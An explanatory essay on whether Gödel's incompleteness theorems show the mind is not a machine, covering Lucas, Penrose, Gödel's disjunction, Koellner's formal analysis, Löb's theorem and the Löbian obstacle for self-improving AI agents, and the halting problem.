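Alan Turing replied to the argument from Gödel's theorem eleven years before Lucas published it. In a 1950 paper on whether machines can think, he considered a "mathematical objection" that every machine has questions it cannot answer correctly, while the human mind supposedly has no such limit. Turing answered that people had asserted this about the human mind without proving it. He added that humans often give wrong answers too, and that someone who finds a question a machine gets wrong has scored a "petty triumph" over that one machine. As Lucas quotes him, there "would be no question of triumphing simultaneously over all machines".

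Lucas replied that he was claiming only that minds are different from machines, not that they are better, and that one difference is enough. He described the dispute as a game. A mechanist, someone who believes the mind is a machine, goes first and names a machine as a model of the mind. Lucas then looks for something the mind can do and this machine can't. He wins if he can find such a thing for every machine the mechanist names. It doesn't matter if another machine could do that thing, because the mechanist needs a single machine that can do everything the mind can.

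In numbered form, Lucas's argument is:

1. The arithmetical statements that a machine can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system.
2. If this system is consistent and contains simple arithmetic, it cannot prove its Gödel sentence, so the machine cannot produce that sentence as true.
3. A human mind can see that the sentence is true.
4. Therefore, no machine can do everything that a human mind can do.

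The mechanist can add the Gödel sentence to the machine's axioms, but the extended machine has a new Gödel sentence. Adding a rule that keeps adding Gödel sentences forever doesn't help either, because a machine with that rule is still a particular machine with its own Gödel sentence. Lucas concludes that the mind "always has the last word".

Only the second line of the argument comes from Gödel's theorem. The argument also needs premises about what machines are and what minds can see to connect the theorem to the conclusion that minds are not machines, and critics have attacked both premises.

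### From machines to formal systems

Lucas argues that a machine has a fixed number of basic operations and built-in assumptions, so if we write the assumptions as axioms and the operations as rules, a record of what the machine does becomes a proof in a formal system. Krajewski accepts this for anything a Turing machine can do. He includes neural networks because machine learning does not enlarge the class of functions that a computer with unlimited time and memory can compute.

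Identifying which of a machine's outputs count as its theorems is harder. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Daniel Dennett objected that people do not sit around uttering theorems. They joke, make slips of the tongue and contradict themselves. If a computer simulated every neuron in a mathematician's brain, the program would follow its rules exactly, but the simulated mathematician could still make mistakes in arithmetic. Lucas's argument depends on the formal system whose theorems are the mathematician's considered assertions, and a program that runs without errors does not guarantee that those assertions are consistent.

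Some machines also retract their earlier statements. Hartley Rogers suggested one that adds unproved conjectures to its axioms and drops any that lead to a contradiction. Putnam later wrote that programs that revise their earlier statements "are not of the kind to which Gödel's Theorem applies".

For example, a machine could start from Peano arithmetic and go through all arithmetical sentences in order, accepting each one provisionally and switching to its negation if it ever derives a contradiction from that sentence and the ones it accepted earlier. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the machine changes its verdict on any given sentence only finitely many times, so it eventually settles on an answer to every question in arithmetic, and its final answers never contradict one another. Gödel's theorem does not rule this out, because no algorithm can tell which verdicts are final.

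Some of the machine's final answers must be false, because Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can define the set of all arithmetical truths. Lucas makes a similar point against Rogers. He argues that such a machine might accept the negation of a Gödel sentence, and that a machine that can make this mistake is no model of the human mind. But his reply works only if humans never settle permanently on a false belief about arithmetic, which Gödel's theorem gives no reason to think.

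Both sides also have to idealise. Boyer objected in 1983 that a person makes only finitely many statements in a lifetime, so a machine could simply store them all. Lucas answered that the question is what a living person could do, not what the final record contains. This is fair, but it means he is comparing an idealised machine with an idealised human who has unlimited time and paper, and what real people do is weak evidence about what that human could do.

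### Putnam's objection

In *The Gödelian Argument*, Lucas (2003) recalls that when he first put his argument to Putnam, Putnam objected that nobody can know a Gödel sentence is true without knowing that its system is consistent. Gödel's proof alone does not establish that consistency.

Lucas answered that we can often establish a system's consistency from outside it, as Gentzen did for Peano arithmetic. But the game requires him to do this for any machine a mechanist might name. Krajewski gives the example of NF, a set theory that the philosopher W. V. Quine proposed in 1937. Logicians could write down its Gödel sentence, but for decades they did not know whether NF was consistent, and they could not find out from Gödel's proof. Randall Holmes and Sky Wilshaw completed a computer-checked proof of its consistency only in 2024.

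Lucas also tried to shift the burden of proof to the mechanist with two tests, which he compares to university examinations. He first asks whether the proposed machine is consistent. If the mechanist cannot vouch for its consistency, the machine fails the first test, because an inconsistent system proves everything and so cannot model a mind. If the mechanist does vouch for its consistency, Lucas infers that the machine's Gödel sentence is true, and the machine fails the second test because it cannot prove that sentence.

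A machine can be consistent even if nobody is able to vouch for it. A mechanist who honestly answers "I don't know" has not admitted that the machine is inconsistent, so Lucas has no grounds for rejecting it. A mechanist who vouches for the machine may be mistaken, and Lucas would then declare a false sentence to be true. Krajewski adds that no algorithm can list all and only the consistent machines. So if Lucas assumes that the mechanist always answers correctly, he assumes that at least one person has an ability that no machine has, which is what he set out to prove.

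Krajewski also proves that any fixed method for winning the game is self-defeating. Such a method would be an algorithm that takes the program of any consistent machine and returns an arithmetical sentence that the machine does not assert.

1. Since the method is an algorithm, there is a machine, M, that asserts exactly the sentences that the method returns for all the programs it can answer.
2. Suppose these sentences are consistent with one another. M is then a consistent machine, so the method must return a sentence that M does not assert.
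3. But M asserts every sentence that the method returns, so the supposition is false.

Anyone who follows such a method is therefore committed to a contradiction. When the method returns Gödel sentences, the contradiction arises because an algorithm that returns one for every consistent machine must also return one for some inconsistent machines, whose Gödel sentences are false.

Even after a mechanist has added infinitely many Gödel sentences to a machine, Lucas can produce another. The contest continues into the transfinite ordinals, which extend counting beyond the whole numbers, and no algorithm can name all the ordinals it might require. Lucas responds that he does not follow an algorithm. He says that when the standard names run out, "we invent new ones", by ingenuity rather than by rule.

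This answer avoids Krajewski's contradiction, but it assumes that human ingenuity will succeed wherever an algorithm would fail. Douglas Hofstadter thought that any human would eventually reach a limit too. Someone who already doubts that the mind is a machine may find Lucas's confidence reasonable, but Gödel's theorem does not support it.

### A machine that does not know its own program

Paul Benacerraf argued in 1967 that we may be machines without being able to know which machines we are. To write down a Gödel sentence for a system, a person has to know the system's rules. If the human mind follows rules, they are probably so complicated that nobody could work out the mind's Gödel sentence, let alone see that it is true.

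Lucas replied that if he is a machine, he must be a particular one, and it must be possible in principle to find out which. He granted that the program might look like gibberish to him, but said other mathematicians and computers could help him understand it.

A machine must be a particular machine, but it may be unable to discover its own program and verify that it is consistent. Krajewski imagines robots that evolve on the Moon for many generations until one of them, Luke, has the same mathematical abilities as Lucas. Nobody designed Luke, and his program is too intricate for anyone to understand. Lucas can say that if Luke is consistent, Luke's Gödel sentence is true, and Luke can say the same about Lucas. Neither can get beyond this conditional claim, so Luke might be just as convinced as Lucas that his own mind is superior to any machine.

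According to Krajewski, Gödel's theorem rules out only that the mind is both equivalent to a consistent machine and able to prove the sentence expressing that machine's consistency. The logician Emil Post had reached a similar view by 1941. He noticed that once someone builds a logic machine, "we" can prove a theorem that it does not, but he rejected the inference that man is not a machine. He concluded only that people cannot build a machine that does all the thinking they can.

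### Inconsistent minds and Whiteley's sentence

Putnam also suggested that humans might be inconsistent machines. Gödel's theorem does not cover inconsistent systems, so Lucas's argument would not apply to such a machine.

Lucas admits that people contradict themselves, but says that they are "not so much inconsistent as fallible". He argues that people try to remove the contradictions they notice, and that nobody is willing to assert everything, as an inconsistent system would. He also considers a machine that avoids contradictions by a special rule, such as rejecting the longer of two proofs when their results conflict. He dismisses such a machine as irrational, because it would accept a form of argument on one occasion and reject it on another merely to avoid a contradiction.

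These replies work against a machine that is openly inconsistent, but not against one whose contradiction is hidden. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, built a system that turned out to be inconsistent, but he did not assert every statement before the contradiction was found. There are also "paraconsistent" logics, in which a contradiction does not imply every other statement. Lucas finally argues that we must assume our own consistency in order to think at all. That may be true, but his argument requires us to know that we are consistent, and an assumption we need in order to think could still be false.

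Whiteley (1962), in *Minds, Machines and Godel*, objected that the whole argument looked like "a kind of logical conjuring-trick". His counterexample was the following sentence:

Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula.

If Lucas asserts the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence", he contradicts himself. If he is consistent, he cannot assert it, so it is true, and everyone else can say so. By the standard of Lucas's own argument, other people can then do something he can't. But nobody would conclude that they have a mathematical insight he lacks, because he is barred from asserting the sentence only because it is about him.

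A defender of Lucas can point out that Whiteley's sentence is not exactly like a Gödel sentence. Whiteley's sentence refers to itself in ordinary language and may be defective in the same way as "this sentence is false", while a Gödel sentence is a definite statement about whole numbers and is either true or false. Even so, Whiteley's example shows that a person who cannot assert a sentence tailored to them does not necessarily have limited understanding.

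### Penrose's second argument

Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He applied it to the whole community of mathematicians, whereas Lucas had considered one person at a time. He also proposed that consciousness depends on quantum processes in microtubules, tiny structures inside cells, and that understanding it will require new physics. Most of his critics focused on the argument from Gödel's theorem because they saw little other reason to accept the physics.

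In *Shadows of the Mind* Penrose first concludes that mathematicians do not establish truths using an algorithm that they can know to be sound. Krajewski thinks this much is justified. Mathematicians might still use an algorithm they don't know, or one whose soundness they can't recognise. Penrose found both possibilities implausible, partly because he thought any algorithm behind mathematical understanding would be simple enough for people to grasp in principle. Putnam objected that someone could have the complete text of a program and still be unable to understand it. Large neural networks are a familiar example, since engineers can inspect every number in one without being able to say which mathematical statements it would accept.

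Penrose also had a new argument, which he regarded as the central one and which some reviewers overlooked. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out following a summary by the philosopher David Chalmers. For a mathematician called Ada, it runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures all of Ada's mathematical reasoning.
2. Ada knows that her reasoning is sound, so on this supposition she can conclude that F is sound.
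3. Let F′ be F with the additional axiom "Ada's reasoning is captured by F". On the supposition, the new axiom is true, so F′ is sound as well.
4. A sound system is consistent, so Ada can conclude that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
5. To reach this conclusion, Ada used only her own reasoning and the supposition. F′ contains both, so F′ can prove its own Gödel sentence.
6. Gödel's theorem shows that a consistent system cannot do this.
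7. Therefore the supposition is false, and no formal system captures Ada's reasoning.

This version avoids some of the difficulties with Lucas's because Ada does not have to study F or verify that it is consistent. She infers its soundness from her own, so the argument depends heavily on her knowing that she is sound.

Chalmers thought that the assumption that we can be certain of our own soundness was the argument's weakest point, and argued that it leads to a contradiction by itself. A sentence like Whiteley's shows how. Let K be the sentence "Ada never establishes K with certainty", and suppose Ada is certain that everything she establishes with certainty is true. If she established K with certainty, K would be true, so she would not have established it. She can therefore conclude that she never establishes K with certainty. But that is what K states, so she has just established it. The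 contradiction arises without assuming that Ada is a machine, so she cannot escape it by denying that she is one. It is more natural to give up the claim that she can be certain of her own soundness in such a general form.

Other critics doubted that mathematicians are sound at all. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist, cited Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map. Mathematicians accepted it until Percy Heawood found a mistake in 1890.

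Penrose answered that such mistakes don't matter, because mathematicians can correct them by their own standards. He claimed soundness only for what mathematicians regard as "unassailably" true. McDermott found this term too vague, and it is hard to give it a meaning that helps Penrose's argument. If an unassailable belief is one that could never turn out to be wrong, all such beliefs are true, but Ada may be unable to tell which of hers qualify. If it is one that has passed experts' usual checks, it may still rest on a faulty proof, as Kempe's theorem did for eleven years.

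In *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (1995), the logician Solomon Feferman found a number of errors in Penrose's technical claims. Penrose had stated, for example, that adding a consistent system's Gödel sentence to its axioms always gives another consistent system. Feferman's counterexample is Peano arithmetic with the extra axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". This system is consistent, although its extra axiom is false. Its Gödel sentence implies that the system, and therefore Peano arithmetic, is consistent. This contradicts the extra axiom, so adding the sentence makes the system inconsistent.

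Several of the errors concerned ω-consistency, the stronger condition that Gödel used in his original proof. Penrose accepted that criticism and called his use of the notion "essentially a red herring". Feferman agreed that correcting the mistakes would not by itself damage the argument. His deeper objection was to Penrose's view that people know a system is sound because they understand what its axioms are about and see that they are true. Feferman replied that it is far from clear what the axioms of set theory are about, and that logicians can often justify a system another way, by showing that it is consistent if some weaker or more elementary system is.

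Feferman shared Penrose's conclusion and considered it extremely implausible that the mind is a computer, but he wrote that the argument from Gödel's theorem did nothing to strengthen this conviction.

### Where logicians stand

Most mathematical logicians think the argument fails, according to Krajewski. Putnam wrote that Penrose "mistakenly believes that he has a philosophical disagreement with the logical community", meaning that Penrose had made an error in logic.

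Critics disagree about why the argument fails. Some hold that the mind may be a consistent machine that cannot recognise its own consistency, and others that it may be an inconsistent machine. Krajewski notes that a supporter of Lucas could use this disagreement to claim that the matter is unsettled. But critics do not have to choose between these possibilities, because the argument must rule out both to succeed, and it rules out neither.

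Lucas defended his argument for decades, although he called it "highly controversial" in a book published in 2000. Krajewski wrote in 2020 that the idea still had widespread support, and named Penrose as its most prominent advocate. Some philosophers have proposed variants. In 1999 Storrs McCall argued that a Turing machine can know only what it can prove, so unlike humans, it cannot distinguish truth from provability. However, a formal system can prove that if it is consistent, its Gödel sentence is both true and unprovable in it, so a machine can draw at least this distinction between truth and proof. Jon Cogburn and Jason Megill based another argument on intuitionism, a philosophy that ties mathematical truth to proof. Their conclusion depends on that philosophy, which most mathematicians do not accept.

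### Can machines do original mathematics?

The argument is often accompanied by a much simpler claim, that machines cannot do original mathematics. In a 1950 logic textbook, Paul Rosenbloom concluded from Gödel's theorem that machines cannot solve some problems, and so "brains are indispensable". Feferman believed for other reasons that machines could not share the understanding that mathematicians use to find proofs. He compared the heuristics and inspiration of working mathematicians with a machine that generates every possible proof until it reaches the required one.

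Lucas claimed only that each machine would have one sentence it could not produce as true. He thought machines might one day outdo humans in nearly every respect.

In October and November 2026, AI produced original mathematics of the highest importance. One result concerns a puzzle with on/off switches. Each rule lists three switches with a position for each, and at least one of the three must be in its listed position. The question is whether some setting of the switches satisfies every rule. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the time needed to answer this question grows exponentially with the number of switches. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had refuted the hypothesis by finding an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly.

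OpenAI checked the result with Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider confirms that the statement OpenAI checked correctly expresses the intended result, though with a somewhat weaker bound that is still enough to refute the hypothesis. He also calculates that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ switches and rules, so its importance is theoretical and it will not speed up any real computation. 许 (2026) reports in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, published in China Science Daily, that Impagliazzo and Paturi themselves joined the outside team that examined the work. Impagliazzo described the first version they received as completely unreadable, and the team prepared a clearer one before publication.

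The other result is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was posed in 1859 and was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis implies a tight limit on how much the number of primes below a given size can differ from a standard estimate. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several separate proof checkers had accepted it.

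Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, quotes Alpöge's statement that he found the proof "working with Claude", Anthropic's AI model. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Other results needed much less guidance. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises a *Quanta Magazine* article that contrasts Alpöge's months of work with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

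These discoveries show that machines can do original mathematics, but they do not refute Lucas's argument. Every theorem that Lean certifies from its standard axioms is a theorem of one formal system. If that system is consistent, it has a true Gödel sentence that Lean cannot certify from those axioms.

That sentence does not give humans an advantage either. Someone who believes it needs a reason to think that Lean's logic is consistent. The Lean and Mathlib communities offer one, since two of the checkers they used come with a formal proof that the checkers cannot accept a false proof. That proof is "relative to set theory", so it is only as trustworthy as that set theory. A machine that used the same set theory could also prove the Gödel sentence of Lean's logic, and would have the same reason as a human mathematician to accept it.

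## Gödel's disjunction and the limits of self-certification

Gödel believed that the human mind is not a machine, but he did not think his theorems proved it. In his 1951 Gibbs lecture to the American Mathematical Society, he claimed only a disjunction: either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", or there are mathematical problems it can never solve, or both.

In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, Koellner (2018) reconstructs the reasoning, which concerns an idealised mind with unlimited time and attention and assumes that this mind never proves anything false.

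1. Suppose the idealised mind is equivalent to a machine, so that the arithmetical sentences it can prove are exactly the theorems of some formal system F.
2. Everything the mind proves is true, so F is sound and therefore consistent.
3. By Gödel's first theorem, there is a true sentence that F cannot prove. F cannot prove its negation either, because the negation is false.
4. The mind can prove only what F proves, so it can never settle this sentence.

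If the mind is a machine, some mathematical problem is "absolutely" unsolvable for it. Another formal system could still prove the sentence that states the answer, if only by having it as an axiom, but no human could prove the axiom true.

The argument does not show whether the supposition in line 1 is correct. To show that the mind surpasses F, someone has to prove that F is sound. That proof can be as hard as settling a famous mathematical problem, as the example of Peano arithmetic with Goldbach's conjecture showed.

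Gödel pointed out that some system might generate exactly what humans can prove, although we could never prove it sound. We would then mistake our inability to understand ourselves for a sign that our minds have no limits. In a summary he gave the logician Hao Wang in 1972, which Krajewski quotes, Gödel said that people might even discover such a machine empirically. They could have good evidence, but no proof, that it matched human mathematical intuition.

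Gödel thought that human reason could in principle solve every mathematical problem, which would mean that the mind is not a machine. He hoped for a proof once logicians had resolved the paradoxes about concepts that can apply to themselves, such as truth.

Gödel also thought that the disjunction counted against materialism whichever alternative was true. If the mind surpasses every machine, he argued, it cannot be just the brain, which appears to be a finite machine. If some problems are unsolvable, mathematics cannot be a human creation, because a creator knows every property of what he has created. Neither inference is part of the theorem, and the second is doubtful, since the inventors of chess did not know whether White can always force a win.

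### Koellner's formal analysis

Koellner restates the debate in a formal system called EAT, building on William Reinhardt's work from the 1980s. EAT extends Peano arithmetic with a symbol for truth and a symbol K for what the idealised mind can prove. Under the axioms for K, the mind knows every law of logic, including laws with more symbols than the observable universe has particles, and everything that follows from what it knows. Everything it knows is true, and whenever it knows something, it knows that it knows it. Koellner doubts that this idealisation makes sense, but he grants it because a more powerful mind should be easier to distinguish from a machine.

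Gödel's disjunction is a theorem of EAT. The table gives the results for three claims about the mind, where "equivalent" means able to prove the same arithmetical sentences.

| Claim | Result |
|---|---|
| Some machine is equivalent to the mind | Consistent with EAT (Reinhardt) |
| The mind knows that some machine is equivalent to it | Consistent with EAT (Carlson) |
| There is a particular machine that the mind knows is equivalent to it | EAT refutes it (Reinhardt) |

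EAT's axioms allow the idealised mind to know that it is a machine but not which machine it is, just as someone can know that one ticket in a raffle will win without knowing which one.

The claim in the top row is consistent with EAT, which would be impossible if EAT could prove that the mind is not a machine. So no proof from these axioms, known or undiscovered, can establish that the mind is not a machine. This is a stronger result than finding a mistake in Lucas's argument. Consistency shows only that the axioms leave open the possibility that the mind is a machine, and doesn't suggest that it is one. A supporter of Lucas could still add and defend another principle about the mind, but Koellner finds no such principle among the assumptions that Lucas and the early Penrose made explicit.

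Penrose's second argument, about Ada, needs a concept of truth that applies to sentences that mention truth, and EAT lacks such a concept. In a sequel, *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (2018), Koellner analyses that argument in a richer system, DTK, and proves the disjunction there too. According to a Mathematical Association of America review of an earlier volume, Koellner found Penrose's arguments inadequate, mainly because of how they idealise the mind.

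### Löb's theorem

In EAT the mind knows that everything it knows is true, whereas a consistent formal system cannot prove that all its own theorems are true. Koellner avoids a contradiction by applying the knowledge operator K to sentences rather than to their code numbers, so Gödel's method cannot produce a sentence about whether the mind can know that same sentence.

The logician Martin Löb proved the relevant theorem in 1955. Let F be a formal system to which the second incompleteness theorem applies, and let P be any sentence in its language. If F proves

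If P is provable in F, then P,

then F proves P. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains this as a limit on trust: a proof system can trust itself about a statement only when it already knows the answer.

The theorem follows from the second incompleteness theorem:

1. Suppose F proves "if P is provable in F, then P".
2. Let F* be F with the negation of P as an extra axiom. Since F* proves that P is false, it also proves that P is not provable in F.
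3. Adding the negation of P to F leads to a contradiction only if F proves P, and F* can prove this fact. F* therefore proves its own consistency.
4. A consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so F* is inconsistent.
5. Therefore F proves P.

Suppose a reasoner who uses F could prove "whatever I prove is true". This principle covers every sentence, including 0 = 1, so F would prove "if 0 = 1 is provable in F, then 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, F would then prove 0 = 1. A consistent reasoner therefore cannot prove this principle.

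Adding a formal system's soundness as an axiom does not let it certify itself. An axiom stating that whatever F proves is true creates a new system, F₁, but covers only what F proves, not what F₁ proves. If the axiom also covers the enlarged system, that system is inconsistent by Löb's theorem.

The problem also arises outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they allow self-referential sentences. Many models of agents in economics, computer science and philosophy use these logics. The paper proposes two alternatives that avoid the inconsistency.

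### An agent that wants to approve its successor

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the difficulty that Löb's theorem creates for an AI that modifies itself, which they called the Löbian obstacle. Imagine an agent that acts only when it can prove in F that the action is safe. It is considering a successor that has the same axioms and follows the same rule but finds proofs faster. Checking all the successor's future actions in advance would defeat the purpose of building it, so the agent has to reason in general terms:

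1. The successor will take an action only if F proves that the action is safe.
2. If F proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
3. Therefore, everything the successor does will be safe.

The agent can establish the first line by studying the successor's code, but it cannot in general prove the second. By Löb's theorem, F can prove the second line for a given action only if F already proves that the action is safe. An agent that could prove it for all actions could therefore prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones.

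The same agent could not approve an exact copy of itself. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that a machine in this position cannot even affirm that its reasoning was sound before the modification. The obstacle is therefore not evidence that a successor would be less reliable than the original. It affects agents that require a particular kind of proof before they act.

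One partial solution is to give the successor weaker axioms. An agent that uses F₁ can approve a successor that uses F, because F₁ has an axiom that whatever F proves is true. But the successor can't approve another agent that uses F. A hundred such layers allow a hundred generations, each with weaker axioms than the one before.

Another is to change what the agent has to prove. In the blog post *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, an agent X must avoid "losing". X accepts a successor Y if Peano arithmetic proves that, for every number n, if X can't lose within n steps, then Y can't either. X can accept a copy of itself, because the condition is then trivially true. To see that X is safe, suppose its design ensures that it can't lose in one step. If Peano arithmetic is sound, a successor that X accepts can't lose in one step either. X therefore can't lose in two steps, so neither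 can its successor, and so on. X never has to prove that its own proofs are correct, although the person analysing X has to assume that Peano arithmetic is sound.

Other proposals restrict the setting or the successor. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) showed that certain proof-based agents can approve similar successors in environments with a particular causal structure. *Paradoxes of rational agency* suggests letting the successor prove theorems but not act. This might mean forbidding a machine to rewrite certain parts of its own code.

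Researchers have also tried replacing proof with probability. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers a "heuristic estimator", which weighs arguments that fall short of proof, and finds it plausible that such an estimator could trust itself. Another approach uses "reflective oracles", which give a computation advance access to the output of any computation, including its own. *Seeking Collaborators* objects that this does not seem feasible in our universe. The approach also avoids the hard part of the problem, which is trusting an agent whose actions one can't predict in detail.

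Limiting the length of proofs does not avoid Löb's theorem, because the theorem has a version for proofs of bounded length. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses that version to show how programs can cooperate. Suppose two copies of a program can read each other's code, and each cooperates only if it finds a proof, within a set length limit, that the other will cooperate. If the limit is high enough, the theorem guarantees that both find a proof and cooperate, even though each copy's success seems to depend on the other succeeding first.

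### Evidence other than self-proof

Löb's theorem does not prevent an agent or its developers from testing a successor, asking an outside party to check it, or trusting a weaker system. People still train successors, although Krajewski thinks they cannot prove their own consistency either. A surgeon, for example, can judge a trainee by watching him operate without first proving her own soundness. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a similar approach to AI. It requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period, and concludes that the formal obstacles constrain recursive self-improvement "without precluding its existence".

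Some systems already improve themselves by testing. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues discuss coding agents that edit their own code and favour versions that score well on programming benchmarks, and find that an agent's score can be a poor guide to its potential for further self-improvement. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, adds that a successor's test score is evidence of better performance in real use only under further conditions, which depend on how the successor was selected. These problems are serious, but they concern the quality of the tests and would exist even if Löb's theorem were false.

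### Is self-improvement "ill-posed"?

Angshul Majumdar argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that recursive self-improvement is "ill-posed" if it relies on an agent certifying that it, or its successor, is generally intelligent. The argument defines general intelligence relative to a mix of tasks, a measure of performance and a budget of resources. It then runs as follows:

1. Whether an agent is generally intelligent depends on its behaviour and not on how its code is written.
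2. By Rice's theorem, which the next section explains, no algorithm can correctly decide such a property for every program.
3. Self-certification requires an algorithm that correctly decides, for every possible agent, whether it is generally intelligent.
4. Therefore, self-certification is impossible.

The conclusion depends mostly on the third line, which is not a theorem. A self-improving agent needs verdicts only on itself and on the successors it considers, and it can reject any candidate it is unsure about. It would lose some good successors this way, but it could still improve.

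The use of Rice's theorem is also questionable, because the theorem concerns programs that may run forever, while Majumdar considers agents with limited resources. If a computer can calculate how likely each task is and how well an agent performs on it within those limits, a program could score the agent on the most likely tasks until they covered 99.9% of the probability. With scores from 0 to 1, this would give the agent's average score to within 0.001. Covering more tasks would make the estimate as accurate as desired, so the program might never reach a verdict only if the agent's average were exactly the pass mark.

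Majumdar also argues, in the style of Gödel and Tarski, that no sound formal system can prove "this agent is generally intelligent" for exactly the agents that are. The proof assumes that the system would also prove the negation for every other agent, but a system can prove neither the statement nor its negation. Halting is a counterexample. A sound system can prove "this program halts" for exactly the programs that halt, because it can check a finished run step by step, even though no algorithm can decide halting in general.

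*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) gives a more careful result about gates, which are programs that always finish and decide whether to accept a proposed update. In the unrestricted setting, no gate can accept every improvement and reject every other update. The proof uses an update whose behaviour depends on the gate's decision, making it an improvement only if the gate rejects it. But if evaluation has a fixed limit and there is a known, finite number of proposals, a gate can check them all and choose correctly by the score it uses. The impossibility also disappears if the gate may miss some improvements, since a gate that rejects everything never accepts a bad update. A useful gate must accept some improvements, but it doesn't have to accept all of them.

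### A diagonal argument about language models

In *A Non-Formulable Theorem*, Buono (2026) argues that no coherent and sufficiently expressive "finite syntactic system" can discover its own limits unaided. Such a system has finitely many symbols, starting expressions and rules for rewriting one expression as another. To support this claim, Buono constructs a sentence much like Gödel's, which asserts a limit of the system that the system cannot derive. Buono then applies the conclusion to AI, legal systems, economic models and gene networks.

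The main proof assumes that rules which rewrite one expression at a time cannot produce a statement about all the rules together. Gödel's coding shows this is false. Peano arithmetic also works one step at a time, yet it proves general statements about its own proofs, including that if it is consistent, there is a sentence it cannot prove. Buono mentions that the standard Gödelian argument could replace this part of the proof. That would give the usual incompleteness theorem, which does not prevent a system from proving this conditional statement about its own limits.

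Buono applies the result to a language model by treating the model as a lookup table. The model's parameters are fixed, and it always outputs the most probable next token (a word or part of a word). Each possible text in its context window (the amount of text it can process at once) then becomes a rule for adding one token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of 1,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ rules, a finite number.

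The key premise is that the model is "sufficiently expressive", meaning that it can represent its own rules and reason about what can be derived from them. Buono concedes that practical language models probably do not meet this condition, and that the theorem would then not apply to them directly. A finite table has limits that can be found without a diagonal argument. For example, it cannot output a true equation that is too long for its window. A model with unlimited external memory might be expressive enough, but it would also have to be consistent, and Buono acknowledges that the same model can contradict itself when given different prompts.

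Buono then argues that the limit reappears when a language model works with a verifier, such as a proof checker or a parser that checks the format of data. A parser that checks only whether brackets and commas are in the right places contains no arithmetic, so Gödel's theorem does not apply to it. The theorem does apply to a proof checker such as Lean, but a human mathematician whose proofs had to pass the same checker would face the same limit.

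## What the halting problem and Rice's theorem state

The halting problem is to determine whether a given computer program, started on a given input, will eventually stop or run forever. In some cases this is easy. It is clear that a program that counts down from ten and then exits will halt, and that one that keeps printing "hello" will not. Other cases are as hard as famous questions in mathematics. For example, a program could check the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It would halt if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false.

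A yes-or-no question about a class of inputs is undecidable if no single algorithm answers it correctly, in finite time, for every input. The halting theorem states that the halting problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine correctly, for every program and input, whether the program halts on that input.

Textbooks usually credit the halting theorem to Alan Turing's 1936 paper *On Computable Numbers*, but Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, point out that the word "halt" does not appear in it. Turing's machines are meant to run forever, printing the digits of a number. He proved that no machine can tell, for every machine, whether that machine will ever print a particular symbol. The two problems are almost the same, because a programmer can make any program print a special symbol just before it stops. Stephen Kleene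 published the halting version in 1952 and Martin Davis gave it its name in 1958.

### A program that does the opposite

The usual proof assumes that a perfect halting checker exists and uses it to build a program that the checker gets wrong. A program is text, so it can be the input to another program or to itself, just as a word-counting program can count the words in its own code.

1. Suppose there is a program H that always finishes and says correctly, for every program p and input x, whether p halts on x.
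2. Build a program q that takes the code of any program p as input and asks H whether p halts when given its own code.
3. If H answers "halts", q goes into an endless loop. If H answers "runs forever", q stops at once.
4. Run q on its own code. It now asks H whether q halts on its own code, and does the opposite of what H predicts.
5. H's answer is therefore wrong, which contradicts the supposition. No such H exists.

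The proof makes no assumption about how H works, except that a Turing machine could run it. H could be a neural network or use methods that nobody has invented yet.

Anyone with a copy of a real checker can build its q. The checker will either give a wrong answer about q or never answer. If it outputs "halts", q runs forever, and if it outputs "runs forever", q halts. If it never answers, q never halts because it keeps waiting for the answer. Someone who knows which of these happens therefore knows what q does, even though the checker failed.

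### Each case has a correct answer

The theorem states that every checker fails on some case. No single case defeats every checker, because either yes or no is the right answer, and some checker gives it. The same is true of any finite list of cases. Bédard (2025) explains in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* that an algorithm for a finite set can simply contain a list of its members. For 1,000 cases, one of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible lists of answers is correct, although the theorem doesn't help find it.

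Turing made a similar point about a sequence of 0s and 1s that records which machines print digits forever. No machine can compute the whole sequence. Turing thought people might be able to calculate any given number of its digits, "but not by a uniform process". They would eventually need an essentially new method to get further.

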